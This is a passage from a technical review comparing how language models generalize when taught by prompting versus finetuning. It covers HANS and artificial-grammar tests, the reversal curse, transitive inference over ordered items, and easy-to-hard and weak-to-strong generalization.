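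Comparing the largest prompted model with the smallest finetuned one puts prompting 11 points ahead, much as in the earlier studies. But finetuning leads by 11 points when both models have 13 billion parameters, and the two methods nearly tie when both have 30 billion. The apparent advantage of prompting in the first comparison therefore comes from model size.

The 11-point lead for finetuning was measured at model sizes where prompting barely works. Working back from the 60.5% gives scores of about 53% for the prompted 13-billion-parameter model, about 50% for the prompted 6.7-billion-parameter model, and about 63% for their finetuned versions. The lead therefore shows that finetuning starts to work on this task at a smaller model size than prompting does. It doesn't show that finetuning resists misleading cues better once both methods work. With MNLI examples, finetuning similarly leads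 by 9 points at 6.7 billion parameters and 8 at 13 billion, and the methods tie at 30 billion.

Even the 30-billion-parameter model, with 16 MNLI examples in its prompt, generalized well to HANS in only 4 of the 10 draws. It averaged 56.7% on HANS, with a best score of 72.3%. Which 16 examples a model gets can matter more than whether it is prompted or finetuned on them.

The experiment doesn't show how prompting and finetuning compare on PAWS, where GPT-3's lead was largest. Always giving the majority answer on QQP would score 63.2%. Only 10 of 70 finetuned models beat that score, and the prompted 30-billion-parameter model averaged 42.0%. A model that hasn't learned the task can't be used to test generalization. Mosbach and colleagues also left out GPT-3 because its provider didn't disclose how the finetuning service worked, so it's unknown whether a finetuned GPT-3 would have matched the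 prompted one.

The main result also holds for a second family of models. In tests using RTE examples and Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, finetuning beat prompting by 2 to 8 points at four of five sizes and tied with it at the fifth. LoRA performed about as well as full finetuning on RTE. Replacing the pretrained output layer with a random one gave worse results overall, which again suggests that experiments comparing finetuning with prompting should keep the pretrained layer.

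### Choosing checkpoints

Finetuning changes the model with every update, so the experimenter has to choose which checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to test. The differences above come from the checkpoints with the best in-distribution scores. Mosbach and colleagues also tried choosing the checkpoints with the best scores on HANS itself. The next table shows finetuning's lead over prompting, in points, with the same model size for both.

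| Model size | RTE, chosen in distribution | RTE, chosen on HANS | MNLI, chosen in distribution | MNLI, chosen on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 2.7B | 3 | 11 | 1 | 4 |
| 6.7B | 12 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| 13B | 11 | 14 | 8 | 11 |
| 30B | −2 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

Mosbach's team conclude that finetuning beats prompting out of distribution at 30 billion parameters. On these numbers, that conclusion depends on choosing checkpoints by their HANS scores, which turns a near tie into a clear win for finetuning.

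Picking the checkpoint with the highest HANS score favours finetuning, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high and a prompted model has no checkpoints to pick from. Suppose a run has ten checkpoints whose HANS scores vary independently around 60%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of the ten will score about 64.6% on average. Real checkpoints from one run resemble each other, which reduces the effect, though HANS scores did fluctuate heavily during some runs.

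An experimenter could give prompting a similar advantage by choosing among sets of examples. Using the best of the ten sets drawn would raise the 30-billion-parameter model's HANS score from 60.5% to 65.4% with RTE examples, and from 56.7% to 72.3% with MNLI examples. That would eliminate most of finetuning's lead with RTE examples and put prompting ahead with MNLI examples. The two kinds of selection are not exactly equivalent, because this one keeps only one run out of ten, whereas checkpoint selection improves every run.

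The favourable checkpoints show that finetuning on 16 examples often produces, at some point, a model that handles HANS fairly well, even if it can't be identified from in-distribution scores. Finding it may not take much data. In one experiment with the 13-billion-parameter model, scores on 50 random HANS examples correlated at 0.99 with scores on the full set, so someone with 50 labelled examples of the new kind could reasonably choose checkpoints this way. A fair comparison would then let the prompted model use those 50 examples too, either to choose a prompt or as part of it.

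### A test with artificial grammars

HANS has two other weaknesses for this purpose. Nobody can say exactly how far it is from RTE or MNLI, and the models may have seen some of the data in pretraining. Ghosh and colleagues propose three conditions for a fair comparison:

- The task must be exact enough to establish which test items are in distribution.
- Both methods must get equal resources, including the same examples and the best of their respective settings.
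- The score must mean the same thing for both methods.

They meet the first condition with artificial languages. A grammar expands symbols step by step until only digits remain, and each symbol has two possible expansions with equal probability. For example, part of a string might develop as

A14 → A10 A11 A12 → 31 645 87

This takes four choices, one for A14 and one for each of the three symbols below it, so the fragment has a probability of (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. A full string joins five or eight such fragments and is 30 to 72 digits long. The models get no instructions, only valid strings, either in the prompt or as finetuning data, and have to pick up the pattern from these.

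For the third condition, the team compare the loss on valid strings with the loss on invalid ones. They average the loss over each string's tokens, and a prompted model has the example strings in its context. To make an invalid string, they add, delete or replace one token and check that the result violates the grammar. The score is the AUC, the probability that a random valid string has a lower loss than a random invalid one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

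The AUC improves only if the model separates valid strings from invalid ones. A low loss on valid strings wouldn't be enough by itself, because a model that has learned only that the text consists of digits will have a lower loss than before on both valid and invalid strings.

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, are more willing to compare losses directly. They measure how many bits each method saves on held-out text:

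gain = log₂ [p(text after learning) / p(text before learning)]

Prompting and finetuning start from the same model, so their gains have a common baseline. On average, the gain equals the information stored about the text, plus a correction to the model's general expectations, minus whatever the model fails to use. The correction includes learning that the text consists of digits. The two positions are therefore compatible, because the gain fairly measures which method predicts text better, while the AUC is better for measuring whether a model has learned the grammar.

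Ghosh and colleagues also criticize Mosbach's study for lacking a comparable score, which seems too harsh. Mosbach's team counted an answer as correct if the model gave the right word a higher probability than the wrong one. This score compares two continuations with the same weights and prompt, much as Ghosh's own test on MNLI does.

### Results on the grammars

The experiments cover 18 models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, and six languages made from two grammars and three sets of symbols. The team finetuned for 50 passes over the data and used the best pass. For prompting, they repeated the examples 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times and used the best number. These are sensible choices, but they let the team pick from 50 results for finetuning and only five for prompting. However, the team didn't search for the best learning rate, which could have made finetuning's results worse.

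In distribution, finetuning outperformed prompting for most models, and its lead grew with the number of examples. With enough examples (512, for instance), every finetuned model reached an AUC above 0.99. Prompting results varied far more: with up to 32 examples, the average AUC for each model family ranged from 0.59 for Llama-3 to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Larger or newer models weren't reliably better. Among models of about 7 billion parameters, prompting came close to finetuning for Qwen-2.5, Mistral and Llama-2.

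To test generalization, the team changed between one and five rules of the grammar. The first change replaces the sequence 123 with 132. Finetuning did better than prompting in distribution, but the two did about equally well on the new languages, and both did well only on the one closest to the original. The tie on the more distant languages is weak evidence that the methods generalize alike, because neither generalized much.

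This shift also differs from the one between RTE and HANS, which is a covariate shift, with new inputs but the same rule. Here the rule changes, so a model that has learned the first grammar perfectly should reject 132, which is correct in the second. The grammar experiment therefore measures how far a model tolerates changes to a rule, and provides little evidence about whether it avoids shortcuts.

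How well prompting worked depended heavily on which symbols were used. With Qwen-2.5-7B, replacing digits with tokens that had barely appeared in pretraining made prompting much worse, although the grammar was the same. Finetuning was less sensitive to the change. A study that used only the rare tokens would therefore find a large advantage for finetuning, larger than it would find using only digits with the same model and rules.

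The two methods can also get equal scores but learn different things. Ghosh's team correlated the two methods' losses on the same test strings. The correlations were positive but below 0.8, and they tended to fall as the number of examples rose. As the models got better at the language, the two methods tended to differ more in which strings had low loss.

### Why MNLI gives a different result

When Ghosh and colleagues repeated their comparison on MNLI, finetuning did better out of distribution as well. One of their two explanations for the discrepancy is that the models may have seen MNLI in pretraining. The dataset dates from 2018, and Qwen-2.5-7B, released in 2024, did much better on it than the other models. Such exposure could explain differences between models, but it doesn't obviously explain why finetuning beat prompting.

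The other reason is more convincing. The distribution shift was a change of genre, so a model might learn from pairs in one genre and answer questions about pairs in another. Neither method's results changed much between familiar and unfamiliar genres. If the shift makes little difference, the out-of-distribution test is close to a second in-distribution test, and the same method should do better on both.

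They describe this result as consistent with Mosbach's, but the two studies ran different tests. Mosbach's models learned from MNLI and were then tested on HANS, which contains pairs designed to make a shortcut fail. A change of genre doesn't make the shortcut fail. Both tests can be called "out of distribution on MNLI", but the ranking can hold on one and reverse on the other.

*The Generalization Spectrum* (2026) gives each training example its own series of test variants, increasingly distant from it, which is one way to make natural tasks more exact. The paper describes the existing evidence on prompting and finetuning under distribution shift as mixed.

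How prompting and finetuning compare also depends on the kind of output. In *Unveiling the Generalization Power of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared Llama-2-7B finetuned on 2,000 to 6,000 examples with the original model given a handful of examples in its prompt. On new datasets, the finetuned model did better at inference and paraphrase detection and about as well at sentiment classification, but worse at writing summaries and questions. They suggest that a small, fixed set of answers makes it easier to transfer what finetuning has taught. The comparison isn't matched, because the finetuned model had far more examples, but the results are a reason not to extend findings from yes-or-no tasks to writing. The results also don't extend to newly taught facts, where Lampinen and colleagues found that prompting generalized more flexibly overall.

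### What researchers still can't equalize

Prompting and finetuning on the same examples can use different amounts of compute, and an experimenter who wants to match them first has to decide how many questions the model will answer. A training step uses about three times as much compute per token as running the model, so 50 passes over the examples use roughly as much as running the model over them 150 times. A prompted model reaches that total after about 150 questions, if it rereads the examples each time and the questions are short. Prompting therefore uses far less compute than finetuning for one question, but far more for 10,000. Storing the processed examples for reuse saves much of the compute used in prompting.

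Matching the number of examples is easier now than it was for Mosbach's team, whose models had a context window of only 2,048 tokens, too small for 32 RTE examples. Current prompts can hold hundreds or thousands of examples, but models don't always benefit from the extra ones. In *AdapShot* (2026), the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on one inference task peaked at 78% with 256 examples and then gradually declined. Ghosh and colleagues likewise found that models with 128,000-token context windows stopped improving before their prompts were full. A comparison at 1,000 examples would give both methods the same data, but that might be too many examples for prompting to do its best and too few for finetuning. Comparing each method at its best number of examples would avoid this problem, but the two methods would no longer have the same data.

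## Facts and relations learned from the prompt or from the weights

When researchers teach a model new facts rather than a new task, the model usually generalizes better if the facts are in the prompt than if it is finetuned on them. The difference is largest for questions that reverse a fact, where accuracy can be nearly 100% with the facts in the prompt and nearly 0% after finetuning. The difference is smaller when the facts belong to a larger structure, and finetuning may even generalize better for inferences about ordered items.

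### The reversal curse

Reversing a fact means inverting its relation as well as swapping its two names. From "dogs are a type of mammal", a model should conclude that mammals include dogs, not that mammals are a type of dog. For a fact A R B, where R is the relation, the reversed question gives B and the inverse relation R⁻¹, and the model must supply A. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) uses this definition because the popular shorthand, that models learn "A is B" but not "B is A", can be misleading.

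Berglund and colleagues named the failure the reversal curse. They wrote three sets of 30 facts about invented celebrities, with 30 paraphrases of each fact. One set always put the name first, another put the description first, and the third used both orders so that the model could learn that such facts hold in either order. They finetuned GPT-3 on all three sets, then tested it on facts from the first two with new phrasings. The table gives the percentage of exact answers from the largest model.

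| Order in the training data | Question in the same order | Question in reverse order | Reverse order, with the fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Description first | 96.7 | 0.1 | 100 |

The 50.0% is low partly because a description is harder to match exactly than a name. In reverse, the models did not even assign the right name a higher probability than a random one, in 12 runs with four sizes of GPT-3. Poor tuning is an unlikely cause, since the team tried 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size on a small GPT-3 and 12 on a Llama model, and reversal accuracy stayed near 0%.

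The last column is not a matched comparison, because each prompt contained the one relevant fact and three worked examples, while the finetuned model had to learn all the facts without mixing them up.

Berglund's team also tried prompt tuning on Llama-7B, which freezes the model and trains only a few vectors placed before the input. They trained the vectors on 30 phrasings of a single name-first fact. The model then predicted the description well from the name, but it predicted the name no better from the right description than from a wrong one. Reversal can therefore fail even when the model's weights haven't changed, so feature distortion can't be the whole explanation. Prompt tuning and finetuning both learn by gradient descent on text in one order, and that seems to matter more than where the learned numbers are stored. This evidence is weak, however, because the experiment used only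 one fact.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen and colleagues finetuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on several sets of invented facts and, for a matched comparison, put the same sets in the prompt of a model without this finetuning. They scored each possible answer by its likelihood and never showed the model the options. For the largest sets, they put only a random eighth of the documents in the prompt because the model did worse with very long contexts. The documents overlapped a good deal, but any disadvantage in data was on the prompting side.

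| Test | Training material | What the model has to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity reversals | 3,600 short documents | the name that fits a description | prompting near the ceiling, finetuning near zero |
| Nonsense reversals | 100 comparisons, each in 10 documents | whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp | prompting better, by a smaller margin |
| Syllogisms | 69 pairs of premises | how the two outer terms are related | prompting much better, finetuning above chance |
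| Hierarchy, reversed facts | 2,200 articles on 110 categories | that abmes include gruds, from "gruds are abmes" | prompting better, finetuning above chance |
| Hierarchy, syllogisms | the same articles | that gruds are rony, because abmes are | prompting better |
| Hierarchy, held-out categories | the same articles | everything about a category, from its parent alone | hard for both, with little gain from prompting |

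The finetuned model scored near zero on celebrities, although guessing would score 25%, since each question had one right name and three wrong ones. It did worse because it always gave the highest likelihood to names that had ended a training sentence, whatever the description. It had learned nothing useful about which name went with which description. The gap of almost 100 points therefore combines a failure to reverse with a bias that happens to lower the model's score on this test.

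Unfamiliar words may explain why prompting's advantage was smaller on the nonsense comparisons. When Lampinen's team replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense, prompting became much less accurate on that test too. Invented words prevent a model from relying on what it learned in pretraining, but they also seem to make long prompts harder for it to use. A test with ordinary names might show a larger benefit from prompting.

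The hierarchy copies real categories and properties but replaces the nouns, verbs and adjectives with made-up words. For example, "gruds" are dogs, "abmes" are mammals and "rony" means warm-blooded. Finetuning alone produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts supported the same answer. A model that has learned that birds include eagles, and also that eagles have wings, can conclude that eagles are a type of bird by associating wings with birds, without reversing the first statement.

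Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Latent learning* with models trained from scratch on two versions of a similar hierarchy. When the data contained strong associations, the models did fairly well on held-out facts such as reversals. Accuracy fell when the wrong answers came from the same branch of the hierarchy as the right answer and so shared most of its associations. Above-chance accuracy on reversals after finetuning is therefore weak evidence that a model has reversed a fact.

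The ranking of the two methods also depends on the model. With Flash-8B, a smaller version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, finetuning beat prompting on some parts of the hierarchy, including syllogisms. Lampinen's team generally used one learning rate for finetuning on facts, so some of the moderate gaps might shrink with better tuning. The celebrity result is less likely to change with tuning, because Berglund's team tried many settings.

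Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, found the same gap in Gemini 2.5 Flash when the model wrote out its answers, so scoring by likelihood didn't create the original result. On the hierarchy, the model had to list every valid answer. They also separated strict reversals, where the model can only turn the fact around, from reversals that it could reach through a chain of other facts. On the celebrity data, where all reversals are strict, the finetuned model failed even with 16 attempts per question, and prompting did best.

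Prompting's advantage over finetuning may be less durable for procedures than for facts. In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen's team invented rules for transforming mathematical expressions (sin becomes "meep", for instance) and tested models on new combinations of familiar rules. Prompting generally did better with few examples, but more examples hardly improved it, while finetuning improved steadily.

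### Why finetuning misses the reverse

The loss that finetuning minimizes gives a plausible explanation. For the sentence "A r B", next-token training minimizes

L = −log p(A) − log p(r | A) − log p(B | A, r)

Answering a reversed question depends on p(A | B, r⁻¹), which is not a term in this sum. A training step may add information about B to the model's representation of A, because that helps predict B, but adding information about A to the representation of B wouldn't lower the loss on this sentence. Berglund's team call the update "myopic", though they offer this explanation only as a sketch. A model with the sentence in its prompt avoids the problem because it can attend to both names while answering.

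If this is right, training in which the model sometimes has to produce A given B should fix the failure, and similar training without that step should not. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested both kinds of training in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They used masked language models, which fill in hidden words from the text on either side, and ordinary next-token models. The next-token models were trained on text that gave each fact twice in a row, first with a part hidden and then in full. When the hidden part is A, the model sees B before it has to produce A. Many training facts appeared in both orders, but the test facts appeared only forwards. The table gives the percentage of correct reversals.

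| Facts | Masked language model | Next-token model with a masked copy | Same training, but A is never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial relations | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense comparisons | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Ordinary next-token training scored near zero on these tests. For the natural-language facts, the first two columns compare quite different models (BERT-Large and Gemma 3 4B), so they are weak evidence about which method is better. The last column is stronger evidence because it shows that reversal disappears entirely when one prediction is removed from the training.

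Earlier work supports the same conclusion. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reported that GLM, a model with a different training objective, scored about 80% on one reversal task, while Llama scored 0%. A new finetuning method then raised Llama's score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) kept the next-token objective but trained on every text both forwards and backwards, leaving names and other chosen phrases intact. This greatly improved accuracy on reversals. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) attributes the failures to word order, after its experiments ruled out a misunderstanding of inverse relations. So a language model can represent a reversible fact, but whether it does depends on which predictions it is trained to make.

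However, the successful models may store a fact and its reverse separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues compared the activations for a fact and its reverse and found them far apart. They also trained a linear probe to recognize the step from a fact to its reverse, but for each kind of model, the probe failed to distinguish the reverse from some of the comparison facts. A nonlinear link is still possible, but they found no sign of a simple, reusable operation for reversing facts.

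Training a model to reverse other facts doesn't reliably help either. In the *Latent learning* experiments, Lampinen and colleagues trained models from scratch on 20,000 artificial facts and on the reversals of all but 200 of them. The models learned the facts and could reverse a fact given in their context, but they scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals. With the relevant training document added to the context, they answered most of these correctly if training had included some documents that stated a fact in both orders. Otherwise, accuracy with the added document was about 12%.

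A preliminary result in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) contrasts with these failures. A 1.5-billion-parameter model memorized 100 mother–child pairs, then trained on the reversals of 50. It could then reverse some of the other 50, and longer memorization helped. The result covers only one relation in one small model, so it doesn't outweigh the failures, but it suggests that they may not be universal.

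### Training on inferences made in context

Since prompted models can make inferences that finetuned models miss, Lampinen's team used prompting to write extra training data. They prompted a model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences. They also gave it the whole training set in context and prompted it to work out what followed from one document combined with the rest. They then finetuned on the original documents and the new inferences together.

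Finetuning on the enlarged data largely closed the gap. It did about as well as prompting on the celebrities and in many cases better on the hierarchy. It even improved answers to rephrased training facts, which need no inference. The team also changed the format, splitting documents into single sentences, each a separate training example. Splitting consistently helped with the enlarged data but sometimes hurt finetuning on the original documents. They suggest that splitting helps because, when a document states a fact twice, the model can predict the second statement from the first and so learns little from it.

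The method adds the missing predictions to the training data, so a high score afterwards doesn't show that finetuning has begun to generalize differently. One of the worked examples in the prompt turns "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips", the same form as the nonsense test. Chaudhry and colleagues tested this by teaching Gemini 2.5 Flash two hierarchies and adding inferences for only one of them. The extra data improved strict reversals on that hierarchy, most likely because it contained the test statements. On the other hierarchy, it gave no measurable improvement over plain finetuning.

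This limitation may not matter much to someone who knows in advance what users will ask. But it does matter for claims about generalization, because the model made the inference while it had the facts in context, and finetuning then stored the result.

### Facts that a question fails to reach

A model that answers wrongly after finetuning may still have the fact in its weights. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) trained two copies of a small model, Pythia-410M, on invented countries and their capitals. It first trained one copy on 1,000 facts written only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), and the other on the same facts written in five forms, including questions and dialogues. It then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements. The percentages below are for the new facts.

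| How the question ends | First stage with statements only | First stage with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| "The capital of X is" | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| "X's capital is" | 3.9 | 16.5 |
| "- Capital of X:" | 0.0 | 97.7 |

Neither copy had seen the last two forms in training. Making the second stage four times as long left the result at 0.0%. Even a first stage with wrong capitals raised it to 63.9%, so the model must have learned something about how to answer, separately from the facts. The pattern also appeared with LoRA.

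Jang and colleagues steered the statement-only copy with the difference between the activations that two question forms produce just before the answer. Accuracy on the last form rose from 0.0% to 92.1%. A researcher who only prompted this finetuned model would conclude that it couldn't generalize to the new form at all, even though steering can recover nearly every fact. The country comes before the capital in all these questions, so the experiment doesn't test whether steering could recover a reversed fact.

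Written reasoning somewhat helps a model recall facts in the reverse of the order it learned them. Chaudhry and colleagues first finetuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on the facts, then used a few model-written examples and reinforcement learning to train it to search its memory before answering. Given a description, the model named a celebrity it remembered, recalled that person's description in the order it had learned, and tried another name if the two didn't match. This worked better than plain finetuning but much worse than putting the facts in the prompt. The model has to come up with the right name before it can check it, so the team had also trained it to produce random names from the list.

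The same training helped more where the model could combine several facts. On syllogisms, it worked almost as well as prompting, and the improvement carried over to a second hierarchy on which the model had received no reinforcement learning. On strict reversals in that hierarchy, it still did much worse than prompting. Reasoning can make up for some of what finetuning misses, but mostly by chaining predictions that the model already makes well.

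### Ordered items

Models can be better at transitive inference, in which they learn that A > B and B > C and conclude that A > C, when they learn the relations in the weights rather than from the prompt. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to compare images from a ranking of seven. To study learning in the weights, they kept the ranking the same throughout training. To study in-context learning, they gave each sequence a new ranking and listed the order of every neighbouring pair. In both cases, the training questions were only about neighbours.

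The models that learned in their weights also ordered images that weren't neighbours, and did better the further apart the images were. The in-context models found the matching pair in the sequence and copied its answer, which failed when there was no such pair. They learned to infer the missing comparisons when they were trained to do so, or after pretraining on linear regression problems. So their failure was learned in training, much like finetuned models' failure to reverse facts.

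Learning in the weights has an advantage here because a model can fit all the neighbouring pairs by giving each item one number. Comparing these numbers also gives the right order for every other pair. Facts about celebrities don't have this kind of structure.

The evidence from large language models is weaker. Geerts and colleagues found that models answered better when the order in the prompt agreed with common knowledge (whale > dolphin > goldfish) than when it didn't, and they take this as a sign that knowledge in the weights supports transitive inference. But a model may already know that whales are bigger than goldfish, without inferring it. They also didn't finetune the large models on the same orders. The wording of the prompt affected the results too, since six of seven models did better when asked to imagine the items on a number line than on a circle. The experiments with small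 models show that the advantage of prompting isn't a general result of how transformers learn, but they don't establish which method is better for ordered facts in a large pretrained model.

### An order with one exception

In *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, Luke Cheng and Samuel Lippl compare three ways of training a pretrained model on ordered items. They add a single result that breaks the order and give a theory of which errors should follow.

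Suppose nine teams are ranked 1 to 9 by strength. In the training data, team 1 beats team 2, team 2 beats team 3, and so on, but team 6 also beats team 4, so teams 4, 5 and 6 form a loop. A sensible learner would remember the exception and still conclude that team 1 beats team 3 and that team 3 beats team 7.

The theory treats training as ridge regression, which fits a linear readout to fixed features while penalizing large weights. The model's score for "j beats k" is then

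r_j − r_k for a pair outside the training data, and

m·y + (1 − m)(r_j − r_k) for a training pair, with m = α/(α + 1/c)

Here r is a rank that the model assigns to each team, y is the correct answer (+1 or −1), and a positive score means "yes". Two quantities determine the result:

- α measures how far the model represents a pair of teams jointly. At 0, each team has its own separate features, so the model learns ranks and can't store an exception. At 1, every match-up has its own features, and the model can memorize any result but infer nothing about other match-ups.
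- 1/c is the strength of regularization, the penalty on large weights.

Without regularization, solving the theory's equations for the nine teams gives these ranks.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.08 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | −0.08 | −0.41 | −0.94 |
| α = 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.14 | −0.01 | −0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.01 | −0.14 | −0.49 |

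The exception lowers team 4's rank and raises team 6's, and the ranks of their neighbours shift in the same directions. At α = 0.2, team 3 still ranks above team 7. At α = 0.4, team 3 ranks just below team 7, so the model wrongly predicts that team 7 would win. Regularization has a similar effect. With α = 0.2 and 1/c = 1/3, the ranks are exactly those in the second row.

Regularization also has an unexpected effect on the training pairs. Without it, m is 1 and the model memorizes all of them. As regularization grows, m falls and the ranks count for more. Both rows rank team 6 above team 4, which agrees with the exception but contradicts the ordinary results that team 4 beats team 5 and team 5 beats team 6. The model therefore eventually gets those two results wrong while still getting the exception right.

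Cheng and Lippl tested these predictions with real and invented sports teams and with poker hands, where such loops really occur. They averaged results over 100 random datasets for each kind of team and 50 for each version of the poker task. For their linear probe, they retrained only the model's output layer.

| Method | Models | Passes over the data | Inferences from an order without exceptions |
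|---|---|---|---|
| Full finetuning | Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3.5 2B | 100 | broadly above chance |
| LoRA, rank 32 | the same two, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3.5 4B | 10 | mostly above chance but less accurate, and worst on Llama 3.2 1B |
| Linear probe | all four | 50 | strong |

With the exception added, the choice of method changed how many errors the models made much more than where they made them. Under all three methods, the models were more accurate within the groups 1–3 and 7–9 than across them, and only comparisons across the groups sometimes fell below chance. Among the training pairs in the loop, accuracy was lower on the two ordinary results than on the exception, and only the ordinary results ever fell below chance. In two longer versions with 11 items, adding more ordinary items hurt generalization more than lengthening the loop did, which the theory also predicts.

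This comparison can't show whether LoRA's lower accuracy comes from a limit of low-rank updates or from too little training. Full finetuning made ten times as many passes over the data, and Cheng and Lippl chose representative settings instead of searching for the best ones. They note that LoRA might improve with longer training or better tuning.

Lowering LoRA's rank also didn't act like strengthening a regularization penalty, though both are supposed to limit how much finetuning can change a model. A stronger penalty on the linear probe lowered accuracy much as the theory predicts, while a lower LoRA rank often raised accuracy on the training pairs in the loop. On an order without exceptions, the middle ranks of 16 and 32 tended to do best.

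Existing knowledge also affected the methods differently. On poker hands without an exception, models usually generalized better from the true order than from the reversed one, though Llama 3.2 1B did the opposite. Fully finetuned models were more accurate at one end of the poker order than at the other, while the linear probe's errors followed the same pattern as for sports teams. The theory can't explain this because it treats all items as interchangeable.

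## Training on easy or weakly labelled data and testing on hard questions

Language models that learn from easy questions often do nearly as well on hard questions as models that learn from hard ones. Hase and colleagues found this with prompting and with a form of LoRA. Using full finetuning, linear probes and prompting, Burns and colleagues found that a strong model can outperform the weaker model whose labels it learned from. Both findings vary less across methods than findings about new facts or shifted images do. The methods agree less on tasks that need written reasoning, and recent work with newer models finds much less transfer from easy to hard questions.

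Both studies address the same practical problem. Hard questions are expensive to answer correctly, and even experts get many of them wrong, so developers would like to train models on answers that people can give cheaply and reliably.

### Easy examples, hard test questions

Hase and colleagues tested the pretrained model Llama-2-70B on four sets of questions. They measured the gap between its zero-shot accuracy and its accuracy after training on hard questions. The last column of the table gives the share of that gap recovered with easy examples in the prompt, with a 95% interval.

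| Question set | Easy questions | Hard questions | Share recovered by prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school science | grades 3 to 5 | grade 8 | 96% ± 10 |
| MMLU-STEM-5, science, mathematics and computing | high school | college | 97% ± 59 |
| StrategyQA, yes-or-no trivia | combine 1 or 2 facts | combine 4 or 5 facts | 72% ± 93 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems | 2 or 3 steps | 6 to 11 steps | 79% ± 60 |

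The study measures hardness in seven ways: school grade, the number of reasoning steps, an expert's rating, the kind of thinking required (from remembering to evaluating), the length of the question, the length of the answer, and how poorly smaller models predict the answer. These measures correlate only weakly with each other, so the finding doesn't depend on one definition of "hard". On ARC, the share was 98% when hardness was measured by expert rating and 100% when it was measured by the kind of thinking required.

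All the shares in the table lie between 70% and 100%, but most of the intervals are very wide. The StrategyQA interval runs from −21% to 165%, so easy examples might be useless there or might work better than hard ones. Only the ARC result is precise enough to show that easy examples work about as well as hard ones. Testing on questions of every difficulty narrows the intervals (to 87% ± 32 for StrategyQA), but is a less demanding test.

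The prompts contained ten examples, or eight for StrategyQA and GSM8K. The linear probe and QLoRA (LoRA on a model whose frozen weights are compressed to save memory) each used 160. With QLoRA, the share was again between 70% and 100% on ARC, MMLU and StrategyQA, but GSM8K looked worse. Hase's team point out that easy examples did as well as hard ones on GSM8K questions of all difficulties. That comparison used prompting, so it doesn't explain the QLoRA result.

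The team describe the share as surprisingly high for "the two most effective training methods", prompting and QLoRA, but make a weaker claim about the probe. One reason may be that the probe had only a small gap to recover. The next table shows percentage accuracy after training on questions of mixed difficulty and testing on all difficulties. Only the GSM8K scores involve written reasoning.

| Question set | Zero-shot | Prompt with examples | Linear probe | QLoRA |
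|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 85.9 | 91.8 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| MMLU-STEM-5 | 48.3 | 56.8 | 53.0 | 52.8 |
| StrategyQA | 62.4 | 70.0 | 68.8 | 66.4 |
| GSM8K | 4.8 | 56.2 | – | 52.6 |

The probe gains about 3.5 points on ARC, so a 1-point error in its score would change the share by 28 percentage points. The probe is at least as accurate as QLoRA on all three datasets where the team tried both without written reasoning.

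If a hard question costs twice as much to label as an easy one, then more often than not, spending a fixed labelling budget on easy questions gave probes higher accuracy on hard questions than spending it on hard ones. On MMLU, training on easy data also led to higher accuracy on hard questions when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

On college test questions, the share recovered by prompting fell from 74% with eighth-grade examples to 57% with third-grade examples. The other methods also did somewhat worse when the gap in difficulty between training and test questions was large enough.

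### A strong model with a weaker teacher

In weak-to-strong generalization, the training questions can be as hard as the test questions, but some of the labels are wrong. Burns and colleagues finetuned a small model on half of the labelled data and used it to label the other half. They then finetuned a larger model on those labels and compared it with the small model and with a copy of the larger model finetuned on correct labels. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

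The students nearly always beat their teachers, but the gain depended on the task. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but over 40% when teacher and student were close in size. In predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, students recovered only about 10% of the gap.

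Burns's team repeated the experiment on some of the language tasks with linear probes as both teachers and students. The trends resembled those from finetuning, but the scores were lower. With correct labels, probes averaged 72% and finetuned models 82%. The team also used probes to test ideas quickly. One that first worked with probes was an extra loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher. With finetuning, this term raised the median share recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the largest student and the weakest teacher. Much of the shortfall with plain finetuning therefore comes from the training method rather than the weak labels.

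Neither LoRA nor training a probe before finetuning improved on full finetuning. This is consistent with the theory of feature distortion, because the classifiers started with weights copied from the pretrained output layer's weights for the tokens "0" and "1" rather than with random weights.

Prompting gave similar results for the largest models. On seven language tasks, Burns's team put five weakly labelled examples in the prompt. Small student models did poorly, but the largest matched or beat plain finetuning.

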